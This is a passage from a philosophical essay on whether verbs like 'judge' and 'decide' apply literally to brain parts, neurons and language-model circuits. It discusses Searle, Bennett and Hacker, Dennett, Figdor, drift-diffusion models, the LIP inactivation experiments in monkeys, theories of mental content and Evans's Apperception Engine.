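In Sellars's story, people have thoughts before they can report them. At first, Jones's people use the new words only to explain one another's behaviour. Jones then trains a man called Dick to say "I am thinking that p", by approving when Dick's behaviour supports it and frowning when it doesn't. Sellars doesn't claim that there are thoughts nobody could ever learn to report, but the theory seems to allow for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls his view of thinking "proto-functionalist", which means roughly that a state is a thought because of the part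 it plays. A state could play that part without being reportable.

One could also write a commentary on Anthropic's clause about what happens once Claude "has decided" to answer. It would have to drop the suggestion that the question is settled at a particular moment, since the effect in the related test was gradual, and keep only the functional reading.

### Searle's connection principle

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) firmly rejects the view that a commentary can leave out awareness. His connection principle holds that an unconscious state is mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. The principle concerns intentional states, which in philosophy means states that are about something.

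The fuller version of the argument, in Searle's 1992 book, begins by distinguishing literal intentionality from "as-if" intentionality. He points out that people can describe water running downhill as if it were trying to reach the bottom and working out the best route, but if as-if intentionality counted as mental, everything would be mental. A sleeping man's belief that Denver is the capital of Colorado, however, is literally a belief.

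Next, he argues that any genuine intentional state presents its object under some aspect and not others. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. Searle calls this "aspectual shape". He denies that the man's behaviour can settle it, because whatever the man does to get water also gets him H₂O. He also denies that facts about neurons, described as such, constitute it. But while the man with beliefs about Denver is in dreamless sleep, his head contains only neurons and their activity. Searle therefore has to explain how a belief can keep its aspectual shape when nothing present seems able to supply it. He answers that the sleeper's brain can cause a conscious thought with that shape, and that this is all it means to call the belief unconscious.

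Searle holds that a state that could never become conscious isn't mental at all. This goes further than Kant's requirement at B131, which implies only that a representation the "I think" could not accompany would be nothing to the thinker.

In the Ponzo illusion, two parallel lines of equal length lie one above the other between two lines that converge toward the top, and the upper parallel line looks longer. The standard explanation is that the viewer unconsciously infers from the converging lines that the upper line is farther away, and from its distance that it is longer. Searle denies that the viewer makes these inferences, because nobody can become conscious of making them. He also asks who could be performing them. He would say only that the viewer consciously sees the upper line as farther away and longer, and that a brain mechanism that is still largely unknown produces this experience.

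Searle calls this change an inversion and compares it to the one Darwin brought about in botany. People once said that a plant turns its leaves toward the sun in order to survive. Biologists now say that a hormone called auxin turns the leaves, and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. In the newer explanation, survival is an effect of the movement rather than the goal that causes it. He thinks that much apparent psychology is "speculative neurophysiology", meaning guesswork about mechanisms, expressed in mental language.

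His best example is a reflex that keeps vision steady. When someone's head moves, the eyes turn the other way by the same amount, as if the brain were following a rule. Fluid in the inner ear sets off nerve signals, which travel through the brain stem and cerebellum to the eye muscles. Given this mechanism, the rule does seem unnecessary. But conscious decisions presumably have mechanisms too, so a mechanism alone can't rule out a mental description. The connection principle has to do that, so the argument for it matters more than the examples.

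### Replies to Searle

Searle's argument has a gap where he introduces the capacity to cause conscious thoughts. He has just denied that facts about neurons settle aspectual shape. Yet the sleeper's capacity is a fact about his neurons, and Searle lets it settle the belief's aspectual shape because of the conscious thoughts it would cause. A critic can ask why an unconscious state's other effects, such as those on action or further states, couldn't do the same. Fodor and Lepore complain in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that potential consciousness is just the only thing Searle can think of to separate real from as-if intentionality, and that he has no account of why it shouldn't be relative humidity instead.

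Their main objection is that no version of Searle's principle is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky propose that English speakers unconsciously follow certain grammatical rules. If Searle requires only that *some* thought with the same content could be conscious, the linguists' own conscious thoughts about the rules meet this requirement. To contradict the linguists, he has to require that the same unconscious event could itself have been conscious.

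Fodor and Lepore doubt this stronger claim because becoming conscious can change what a state does. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, she can often guess its first letter and number of syllables better than chance. On one explanation, the stored word is active, but not active enough to come to mind. Once its activity crosses a threshold, she can say the word, and its effects are very different. If a state's effects help determine what kind of state it is, the half-remembering may be a different event from the remembering, one that could never have been conscious. They accept that this objection is technical, and it depends on whether events in different imagined situations are the same event, which they aren't sure anyone could settle. But Searle needs the stronger claim to rule out the linguists' rules, and he hasn't defended it against this possibility.

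The words "in principle" also cause trouble. Searle considers people who have the same brain state as everyone else who wants water, but whose brains never let them become conscious of wanting it. He replies that the desire is still accessible in principle, and that something merely blocks it. Critics have used this reasoning against him. Many English speakers pronounce the "ng" in "singer" differently from the "ng" in "finger", and extend the pattern to new words without knowing of any rule. They imagine other people with the same brain state who are conscious of applying a rule. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers also have access to the rule in principle, and something merely blocks it. He could answer that consciousness of wanting water is familiar while consciousness of the rule is invented, but the difference then depends on which people happen to exist.

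Others question whether intentionality depends on consciousness. Gillett, in *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996), relies on Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which explains what a state is about by what states of that type were selected to do, much as biologists explain what a heart is for. González-Castán, in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, argues that Searle's theory gives no coherent picture of unconscious states. There is a tension between the claims that the sleeper literally has a belief, that a belief must have an aspectual shape, and that nothing in him at the time has one except potentially.

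The replies weaken the case against unconscious judging in human beings, but they give much less support to the claim that a language model judges. If Searle is right and the model can't be conscious, then none of its states is mental, and "judge" is at best a figure of speech, whether applied to its features or to the whole model. Fodor and Lepore defend unconscious states in creatures that are conscious at least some of the time, and they find it plausible that nothing incapable of consciousness could have intentional states. So a reader could accept their defence of unconscious inference in people and still deny that a network makes such inferences.

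Gillett's approach could extend to networks if training a network counts as selection in Millikan's sense. Interpretability research might also bear on aspectual shape. Suppose researchers found one feature that responds to water as an everyday drink and another that responds to it as a chemical compound, and the two had different effects downstream. This would be the kind of internal difference that Searle says behaviour can't show. He would answer that the difference is still only physical, but the differences in the sleeper's brain are also only physical while he sleeps, except that his brain can cause consciousness.

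### Bennett and Hacker's objection to judging parts

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that parts of an animal can't judge, whether or not anyone is aware of what those parts do. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they object to scientists who write that the brain believes, infers or decides, including Francis Crick, who wrote that what people see is what their brains believe is there. On their view, these scientists credit a part with what only the whole animal can do, which is like saying that a car's gearbox overtook a lorry. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

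Bennett and Hacker start from Wittgenstein's remark that we can say something sees, is blind or is conscious only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. Behaviour provides the criteria for using psychological words. Someone who can't tell from what people say and do that they are puzzled hasn't learned what "puzzled" means. But a brain doesn't frown, hesitate or ask someone to repeat a question. Bennett and Hacker conclude that "the brain judges" is senseless rather than false, so no experiment could confirm or refute it.

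Bennett and Hacker's argument that a part of a person cannot intelligibly be said to judge depends on their premise that only the kind of thing that could show judgement in its behaviour can be said to judge. The fact that persons judge would not be enough, because some words apply to both a whole and its parts, as Bennett and Hacker accept. A sunburnt man, for example, may have a sunburnt arm. Their premise is open to doubt, because people may learn and check a word by observing behaviour, and the word may still apply to things that cannot behave that way. Similarly, people learned the word "hot" from fires and stoves, but astronomers apply it to the centre of the sun.

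Sellars is of limited help here because his story supports attributing unobserved states to a person, which is different from attributing a person's acts to her parts. He agrees that the concept of a thought includes the idea that behaviour is evidence for it, and he still lets Jones extend the vocabulary of meaning to episodes that don't behave in any way. But Jones always says that *Dick* is thinking, and although the inner episode is about food, nobody claims that the episode thinks about food.

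Bennett and Hacker allow scientists to give an old word a new meaning, but insist that they explain it and stop drawing conclusions that depend on the old meaning. This comes close to requiring a commentary in Sellars's sense. If a neuroscientist says exactly what she means by a neuron's "decision" and reasons only from that, Bennett and Hacker can't object that her claim makes no sense, although they might still ask why she chose that word.

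### Dennett's attenuated versions

Replying to Bennett and Hacker in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007), Daniel Dennett denies that they can tell from their own sense of English what it makes sense to say. He thinks any rules of usage have to be investigated by looking at how people speak. Dennett himself distinguished personal from subpersonal explanation in 1969, and he agrees that it would be a mistake to credit a part of the brain with fully fledged belief. But he thinks it is an empirical discovery that parts of brains do things similar enough to guessing, deciding and believing to justify extending those words to them. These attenuated versions lack much of what belief in a person involves, such as responsibility and full comprehension.

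He compares this with a young child who says that her father is a doctor. She can repeat the sentence and draw a few conclusions from it, but she has only a vague idea of what doctors do, so she "sort of" believes it. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child's partial belief shows in what she says and does, but that nobody has explained what would count as a neuron's partial belief.

They have a point, because belief can come in degrees without everything having some degree of it. The similarity Dennett relies on also shows little unless he says which features matter, since the water that Searle describes running downhill resembles someone choosing a route in some respects too. But Dennett has long argued that complex abilities can be broken down into simpler ones until the simplest need no intelligence, and he treats the attenuated versions as stages in that breakdown. This explains why the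 versions should get weaker further down, but not at which stage a word such as "judge" stops being useful. He would probably say that there is no exact point.

His reply does show that a sentence about a part can be informative without being true in the full literal sense. Suppose a neuroscientist says that a group of cells "guesses" the edge of an object hidden behind another. She implies that the cells produce a definite signal from incomplete information, and that the signal can be wrong. An experiment could show either implication to be false, which would be impossible if the sentence were senseless.

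### Figdor's literalism

Carrie Figdor goes further in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). She argues that when biologists write that neurons anticipate or that fruit flies decide, they mean these words literally and refer to the same capacities as when they apply them to people. Her claim is about what such sentences mean, so any particular one may still be false.

Much of her argument relies on mathematical models that fit both human and nonhuman cases. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for human choices between two options, evidence builds up over time:

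x(t + Δt) = x(t) + vΔt + noise

Here x is the balance of evidence so far, and v is the rate at which it tends to grow, which is higher when the options are easy to tell apart. The choice occurs when x reaches an upper boundary for one option or a lower boundary for the other. In the model, difficult choices take longer and produce more errors. In a 2014 experiment by Shamik DasGupta and colleagues, fruit flies trained to avoid one concentration of a smell had to choose between two concentrations. The closer the two were, the longer the flies took and the more mistakes they made, and the model fitted their choices. For neurons, Figdor discusses models of reward learning, in which the firing of certain cells follows the difference between the received and predicted reward.

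She argues that such models set a better standard for what counts as deciding than the human case, which people happened to know first. Once the standard changes, the word applies to whatever meets it. She also thinks the word is neither a metaphor nor a purely technical term here. Biologists report these findings as results, without signs of metaphor, and a purely technical sense would hide that they chose the word because of what the cases have in common.

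The weak step in the argument is the one from a shared model to a shared capacity. A model very similar to drift-diffusion describes a speck of dust that molecules push about between two walls until it touches one, and nobody thinks the speck has decided on a wall. Figdor could reply, correctly, that in the speck's case x doesn't stand for evidence and the walls aren't options. But then the equation isn't enough to show that the fly or the neuron decides, and something else has to show that x stands for evidence there. She could also point out that a pendulum and an electrical circuit obey the same equation and that both literally oscillate. But "oscillate" is general enough to cover both, and her opponents dispute whether "decide" is equally general or contains something specific to creatures that can consider their options.

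Her evidence from usage is also less helpful for language models, because interpretability researchers hedge inconsistently. Anthropic writes "has decided" without a hedge, while Lindsey and colleagues hedge "thinking about" in the preeclampsia case. If unhedged use is a sign of literal meaning, the same research group means some of these words literally but not others, and readers have no independent reason to believe the difference is deliberate.

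### When the status of the whole is in dispute

Bennett and Hacker object that brain scientists attribute to the brain what belongs to the whole person. This mereological objection applies to language models in its original form only if we grant that the whole model can judge. Everyone agrees that people judge, but there is no such agreement about language models. If the whole model can't judge, a researcher who writes that a circuit judges hasn't taken a property of the whole and assigned it to a part. The claim may still be wrong, but the mistake would be that nothing in the system meets the conditions for judging.

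Even a true description of what the assistant does wouldn't show that a circuit in the network has judged anything. The model produces fluent text, which is the kind of behaviour people usually rely on when they attribute judgement, and Wittgenstein's phrase about what behaves like a living human being does not obviously exclude it. But the text comes from the assistant character as much as from the network, and circuits aren't parts of that character in the way that neurons are parts of an animal, just as an actor's larynx isn't part of Hamlet.

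Dennett and Figdor can each consider whether a circuit judges without first settling whether the whole model does. For Dennett, a circuit might do something like judging in an attenuated sense even if the model has no beliefs in the full sense, although he would be willing to credit the model with beliefs too if doing so reliably predicted its behaviour. For Figdor, a circuit could literally decide if it fitted the right mathematical model of decision-making, whatever the rest of the network does. Her approach gives researchers something to look for, but it would need adjusting for neural networks. The drift-diffusion model is partly about how long a choice takes, and a forward pass goes through the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. Researchers would need a substitute for time, such as the layer at which the eventual answer first becomes the most likely.

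Sellars's account does depend on the whole, though less obviously. His Jones could describe inner episodes as being about food because people's spoken sentences were already about food. If the sentences a language model produces have meaning in their own right, and not only for the people who read them, a researcher can describe states inside the network by analogy with them and say, with suitable qualifications, that a state is about the capital of Texas. Otherwise, the states can't inherit any meaning of their own from the sentences.

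## How computational accounts explain the work without an inner judge

If we explain how people judge by saying that a part of them judges, we still have to explain how that part does it. Philosophers call such an inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". If explaining the homunculus requires another homunculus, the explanation never ends. Computational theories try to avoid this by breaking judging into steps so simple that carrying them out requires no judgment.

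Neuroscientists have tested one such theory on a simple task. Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, had two rhesus monkeys watch a patch of dots on a screen. Some dots moved together in one of two directions, such as left or right, while the rest flickered at random. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets and got a drink if it was correct. Strictly speaking, the monkey judges which way the dots are moving and decides where to look, but researchers use "decide" for both because the task ties them so closely together.

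### The level at which "decide" enters

The vision scientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr's example is a cash register. It adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, such as a total that doesn't depend on the order of the items. It may represent prices in decimal or binary digits and run on metal wheels or transistors.

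An answer at one level of explanation doesn't determine the answers at the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a cash register both add, but Haiku follows a different procedure, with a separate path for the last digit.

In the dot task, the word "decide" comes in at the computational level. The monkey has to end up with one of two answers, preferably the right one and without taking too long. A step in the procedure need not itself be an act of deciding, just as no single wheel in a cash register adds up the bill. Statisticians speak of a "decision rule" at the algorithmic level, but they mean only a rule that assigns an answer to each possible result of a calculation. At the implementation level, a physiologist could describe every voltage and chemical signal without using the word "decide". So a scientist who calls a neuron a "decision neuron" applies a word from the description of the task to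 a piece of the machinery, and needs evidence that this piece does what the word suggests.

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, applies Marr's levels to language models. At the computational level, the model predicts the next token. At the implementation level, it multiplies matrices on parallel hardware. Both are well understood. Kelly thinks the algorithmic level is poorly understood, and that "pattern matching" describes the training task but barely specifies the procedure the model uses to perform it.

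Kelly describes the model's task as producing probabilities rather than making a choice, so "decide" does not obviously apply at the top level. But that description covers only the main stage of training, which rewards next-token prediction. Developers then train assistants to answer some questions and decline others, which is a task with two options. Anthropic's clause about a model that "has decided" to answer makes sense as a description of this task. Whether any stage of the procedure chooses between answering and declining is a question about the algorithmic level.

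### Little men who do less and less

In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended theories that mention little men. He imagined one who lives in a person's head and keeps a library. When the person wants to tie her shoes, the little man takes down the volume on shoe-tying, reads the instructions and pushes the matching buttons on a control panel. Gilbert Ryle had objected to such explanations in 1949. He argued that consulting instructions can be done well or badly, so the little man would need further instructions on how to consult them. Fodor answered that psychologists can replace the little man's abilities with simpler and simpler instructions. The regress ends at elementary operations, which the nervous system can perform without consulting anything.

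Daniel Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that homunculi do no harm in an explanation as long as each is less capable than the one it helps to explain. A programmer may begin with a chart that has a box labelled "evaluate the position", then divide that box into boxes for simpler tasks, and so on. At the bottom, each homunculus only has to remember whether to answer yes or no, so a switch can replace it.

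Suppose the monkey's brain solves the dot task the way most theories propose. At the top level, the monkey has two options and pursues one. A level below, one component measures motion from moment to moment, another keeps a running total, another checks the total against a limit, and another moves the eyes. The component that checks the total comes closest to deciding, since the outcome depends on it. But it only detects whether one quantity exceeds another, and it has no stake in the drink. "Decide" might still apply to it in a functional sense, but the literal sense is hard to defend. Further down, the verb adds nothing to the description of a neuron firing when its inputs raise its voltage far enough, or of a channel in its membrane opening or closing.

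In this case, "decide" stops applying literally one level down, because each component has only some of the ingredients of a decision. By contrast, when a supermarket chain decides to open a branch in York, this may consist of one manager deciding on the budget and another deciding on the site. "Decide" still applies at the second level because each manager has options of her own. So functional decomposition doesn't determine the level at which "decide" stops applying. For a neural network, a researcher would have to find out whether the parts of a circuit make smaller decisions or only contribute a quantity to a larger one.

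In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, John Searle objects to the bottom layer of the decomposition. A switch is physically in one of two states, but he thinks it means "yes" or "1" only to someone who interprets it that way. The decomposition would then need an outside interpreter, which would bring back the homunculus. This would be a serious problem if the lowest layer had to understand its answers. But the channels in a monkey's neurons only have to open and close, and their combined effect moves the eyes whether or not anyone interprets them. Searle's objection does leave the harder question of what makes the running total a total of evidence about the dots.

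A successful decomposition also doesn't show that the whole system never decided, since a clock tells the time although none of its wheels does.

### The drift-diffusion model

Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, explain the running total with two coins in a bag. One is fair and the other lands heads 60% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it as often as she likes and has to say which one it is. Each toss adds a weight to a total that starts at zero. The weight is the logarithm of how much likelier the result is with the trick coin than with the fair one:

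heads: log(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.182

tails: log(0.4 / 0.5) = −0.223

To keep errors of either kind to about 5%, she answers "trick" when the total reaches log 19, or about 2.94, and "fair" when it reaches −2.94. Getting 17 heads or 14 tails in a row would be enough for an answer. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer tosses on average. At Marr's computational level, this result is a reason a system that has to choose quickly and accurately might keep such a total.

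The drift-diffusion model that fitted the fruit flies' choices is a continuous version of this test:

dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the running total and v is its drift, which is greater when more of the dots move together. The noise has size s, and dW is a random step with mean 0 and variance dt. The total starts at 0, and the process ends when the total reaches one of two bounds, +a for one answer or −a for the other.

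Suppose that v is positive, so that +a is the correct answer, and let p be the probability of reaching it. The average value of exp(−2vx/s²) stays constant while the process runs, because the drift lowers this quantity exactly as much as the noise raises its average. It begins at 1, since x begins at 0. At the end, x is +a with probability p and −a otherwise, so

p exp(−2av/s²) + (1 − p) exp(2av/s²) = 1

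and solving for p gives the accuracy:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

The mean time follows from the average position at the end. Noise averages out, so this position must equal v multiplied by the mean time T. It also equals ap − a(1 − p), which simplifies to a tanh(av/s²), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1. Therefore

T = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

With s set to 1, the formulas give these results:

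| Drift v | Bound a | Correct choices | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

Moving the bounds further apart makes choices more accurate but slower. Weaker evidence makes them slower and less accurate, and with half the drift, getting back to 88% accuracy takes four times as long. Gold and Shadlen describe a similar relation in monkeys when the experimenter controls how long the dots are visible. The weakest motion that a monkey could reliably identify fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the viewing time, as it should if the brain adds up independent noisy samples. In a later experiment, reported in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, a model of this kind fitted two monkeys' choices and the spread of their reaction times. Pulses of extra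 motion lasting a tenth of a second affected both choices and reaction times.

The model contains only a sum and two limits, and no part of it looks over the evidence and picks an answer. Gold and Shadlen compare the process to a jury, with the changing total as the deliberations and the verdict coming when the total meets the rule for stopping. The comparison is helpful, but a jury, unlike the model, consists of people who judge.

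The theory could still need an inner judge to choose a, which sets how far apart the bounds are. Closer bounds make decisions faster but less accurate, so the best setting depends on how much speed and accuracy matter. Gold and Shadlen accept that even perceptual decisions involve value judgments of this sort, and that nobody knows how the brain sets the bounds. If the theory relied on an inner judge to set them, it would still contain a homunculus. A learning process that adjusts a according to how many drinks the monkey earns would need no judge, though researchers would have to show that the brain has such a process.

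The model also covers only a narrow range of decisions. Monkeys repeat the dot task for weeks or months, always choosing between two answers, and Gold and Shadlen contrast this with deciding whom to marry.

### How parietal neurons became "decision neurons"

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), toward the back of the brain, receives signals from areas that respond to visual motion, including the middle temporal area (MT), and sends signals to areas that control the eyes. Shadlen and Newsome looked there for neurons that keep firing while a monkey remembers where it is about to look. For each neuron they found, they placed one of the two targets in the part of the visual field it responds to. With the clearest of these neurons, they could usually predict the monkey's choice during the experiment by listening to the firing over a loudspeaker.

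Shadlen and Newsome argued that the firing was neither purely a sensory signal nor purely a command to the eyes. It still predicted the monkey's choice when all the dots moved at random, so that the display favoured neither answer. A command to the eyes should not depend on the strength of the motion, since the eye movement is the same, yet the predictive firing developed faster when the motion was stronger. The firing also predicted the choice less well on error trials than on correct ones. Shadlen and Newsome concluded that LIP activity might be a neural correlate of the decision, and they too used the image of a jury's deliberations. They added that they were "not proposing that decisions in our task are actually formed in LIP", since the area might be following signals from elsewhere.

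By 2007, Gold and Shadlen were describing LIP neurons as representing the "decision variable", their name for the total written as x in the drift-diffusion model. They had good evidence from a version of the task where monkeys could answer at any time. Firing rose steadily, and more steeply for stronger motion. Whether an answer was fast or slow, the neurons for the chosen target reached about the same rate 70 milliseconds before the eyes moved, as if they had hit a bound.

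Results from electrical stimulation also fitted the model. Stimulating neurons in MT influenced choices as extra motion would, which corresponds to a change in v. Stimulating LIP had a small effect on choices and a modest effect on timing, as if it had added a fixed amount to the total, x. But Gold and Shadlen acknowledged that the brain might compute this total elsewhere and only reflect it in LIP. They also listed as an open question whether the decision variable is more than a useful abstraction.

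*The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Huk, Katz and Yates, 2017) describes how scientists used LIP activity to study decision-making while also interpreting that activity using ideas about decision-making. This can be productive, but it makes it easy to treat a neuron's name as a finding about the neuron.

### What happened when researchers silenced the neurons

If LIP neurons compute the monkey's decision, silencing them should make its choices worse. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested this in two monkeys with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. They first measured choice probability, which is how well a neuron's firing predicts the choice after accounting for the stimulus. A value of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. It averaged 0.54 in MT and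 0.70 in LIP, so LIP looked far more involved in the decision.

By contrast, in six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5%. It recovered when the experimenters moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the monkeys didn't shift toward either answer.

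Recordings confirmed that the drug had silenced the neurons. The monkeys also did a control task in which they could look at either of two remembered targets. With LIP silenced on one side of the brain, they chose the target on the opposite side of the visual field, which that half of the brain mostly handles, about 9% less often. So the silencing affected their choices in the control task, which involved no evidence to weigh, but had no measurable effect when they had to weigh evidence.

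Katz and colleagues considered whether other areas had taken over from LIP. They saw no sign of recovery within or across sessions. They also placed both targets on the affected side to limit help from the other half of the brain, and this made no clear difference. They suggested that the decision-like signals in LIP might be feedback from areas where the decision forms, or a product of long training. They also left open the possibility that LIP contributes alongside other areas that can make the decision without it.

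Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, returned to this last possibility. They mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys and silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two of the monkeys did a dot task, and the other two reported which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. The effect faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session.

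Jeurissen and colleagues infer that other areas compensated, and that the earlier study silenced too few neurons to reveal the effect before it disappeared. They summarise this as "causation does not imply necessity". They also suggest that the motion display used by Katz and colleagues may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. This suggestion is less convincing, because Katz and colleagues also tried the dots from the older experiments and found no impairment.

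These results are good evidence that LIP activity can affect choices, but weaker evidence that LIP accumulates the evidence. In the model, losing the part that accumulates evidence should make the monkey less sensitive to motion. Jeurissen and colleagues instead found a preference for one side, similar to the effect of starting x closer to one bound, and no consistent loss of sensitivity. They reply that a preference is expected, because the LIP in the other half of the brain was intact and carries evidence for both answers. But a sceptic could point out that Katz and colleagues saw a similar preference in a task that didn't require accumulating evidence.

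Silencing LIP may be the wrong way to find out where the brain computes the total. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* points out that LIP could affect behaviour and still receive the total from another area. The paper instead looks in LIP for the steps that come before accumulation, which are unlikely to occur in an area that only receives the total.

The mechanism that stops the build-up may be in yet another part of the brain. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, was silenced, LIP activity built up for longer and the firing rate just before the choice rose from 20.6 to 26.4. This suggests that the limit is applied downstream of LIP. If so, the total and the test for stopping are in different places, and there is little reason to say that either place decides.

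LIP's role may also vary with the task. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* reports that David Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort patterns of motion into categories and answer with a hand movement. They silenced LIP and found that it did have a causal role in evaluating the patterns.

Neural activity can look very much like a decision even when no one has shown that it produces one. LIP firing depends on the evidence, rises over time and reaches a common level just before the monkey acts. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* recommends checking whether activity is tied to the moment of commitment in this way, because so many brain signals correlate with choices. LIP passes that check, but its role is still disputed. A very strong correlation can even be a reason to doubt that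 the activity produces the choice. When monkeys judged which way a transparent cylinder was turning, some MT neurons had higher choice probabilities than in any other task Gold and Shadlen reviewed. Gold and Shadlen suspected that these neurons were receiving signals about a decision already made. Similarly, an activation in a language model may be a by-product even if researchers can read the coming answer from it.

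### Whether the total is really about the dots

A speck of dust drifting between two walls obeys the same equation as x, the monkey's total. So if x is a total of evidence about motion, something other than the equation must make it one. Two influential philosophical accounts of mental content disagree about whether that additional factor is part of the scientific explanation.

Frances Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) that a computational theory specifies a mathematical function and shows how computing it helps an organism do something in its normal surroundings. In Marr's theory of vision, for example, an early stage applies a mathematical filter to the pattern of light on the retina. The filter would be the same if the input came from somewhere else. Egan thinks that when scientists say this stage represents edges, they are adding a gloss that connects the mathematics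 to the ability they wanted to explain. The gloss is useful, and scientists can choose it well or badly, but it isn't part of the theory proper.

Egan's view extends naturally to verbs. For her, the theory of the dot task would be the drift-diffusion equation, plus an explanation of why computing it gets the monkey its drinks. "The circuit decides that the dots are moving left" would belong to the gloss. Two scientists who agreed on the equation and its effects but disagreed about "decides" would still agree on what the circuit computes. On this view, writers can use such verbs freely as long as they also state the function, but this gives no reason to take the verbs literally.

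Error poses a difficulty for Egan. When the dots move right and the monkey looks left, x has reached the wrong bound by following the same equation it follows in correct trials, so nothing in the mathematics marks the choice as a mistake. A critic can say that mistakes are among the main things a theory of perception should explain, so content belongs in the theory. Egan would answer that the gloss is there so that scientists can describe such cases as mistakes.

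Nicholas Shea gives content a larger explanatory role in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On his account, a state represents something when its relation to that thing, such as a correlation, helps to explain how the system reliably succeeds at a task. Evolution, learning or a similar process must have shaped the system to perform that task. Training has shaped the monkey to get drinks by looking the right way, and the monkey succeeds because the total correlates with the direction of the dots. The total therefore represents that direction, and when the total is wrong, the error explains why the monkey gets no drink. The speck of dust has no task, so its position represents nothing. Training also shapes a neural network to produce successful outputs, so Shea's account could apply to its activations.

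*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that linking content to success is too strict. A person who holds a map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time, but he is still using a map. Shea could reply that the map owes its content to the people who use it properly. Yetman instead counts a state as a representation if it carries information about some feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The last condition is meant to exclude features that a state merely carries information about. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing its user does with it has to do with ink. It is still disputed whether LIP meets this last condition, though its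 firing clearly carries information about the motion and the coming choice.

None of this is enough to justify "judge" or "decide". Yetman stays neutral on whether a language model's representations are beliefs, and limits the account to states that are supposed to fit the world. A decision is more like an instruction, because the world is supposed to change to fit it. Shea also allows for representations that direct action, so on his view researchers could discover that some brain activity represents leftward motion or that it directs the eyes to the left. But a system can represent leftward motion while only supposing it, and a state that directs the eyes may be part of a reflex with no alternatives. To justify "judge", a researcher would also have to show that the system relies on the first state as true, and to justify "decide", that the second state settled a choice between options.

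## Kant's synthesis and computation compared

Kant holds that synthesis follows rules, that the subject carries it out, and that a thinker must be able to claim the result as her own. The parts of a computational model only add, compare and store. Turning Kant's theory into a program is one way to find out how much of his vocabulary fits such parts, because a programmer has to spell out every step.

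In *The Apperception Engine* (2022), the computer scientist Richard Evans treats the first half of the *Critique of Pure Reason* as the specification of a machine that makes sense of its sensor readings. He quotes the Kant scholar Robert Paul Wolff, who found words such as "connecting" inadequate because "There is no workshop where a busy ego can put together the bits" of experience. Evans responds by giving "combine" an exact meaning. To combine representations is to link them in pairs, by relations such as "is in" or "comes after", until a chain of links joins each one to every other.

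### From two lights to a theory

Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, illustrate an early version with two sensors, a and b, which are each on or off. Some of the readings are missing:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

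The engine searches for a theory that generates a complete sequence of states containing all the known readings. A theory has four parts. In slightly simplified form, one that the engine found for these readings is:

- **Objects:** a, b and a third sensor, o, which appears nowhere in the input.
- **Initial facts:** o is off and a is on. The sensors form a ring, with a linked to o, o linked to b, and b linked to a.
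- **Rules:** If a sensor is off, the sensor it is linked to is on. If a sensor is on and the one it is linked to is off, it will be off at the next moment.
- **Constraints:** Each sensor is either on or off, never both, and is linked to exactly one other.

By default, a fact also stays true until something incompatible replaces it. When the theory runs, "off" passes from o to a, then to b, then back to o. This matches every known reading and fills in the missing ones, with sensor a off at moment 5, b off at moment 9, and both on at moments 1 and 10.

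To find such theories, the program starts with a small stock of objects and properties and a limit on the number of rules, then gradually increases both. At each size, a general-purpose logic solver searches for the theory that fits the readings with the fewest simple statements in its initial facts and rules. When time runs out, the program returns the shortest theory it has found.

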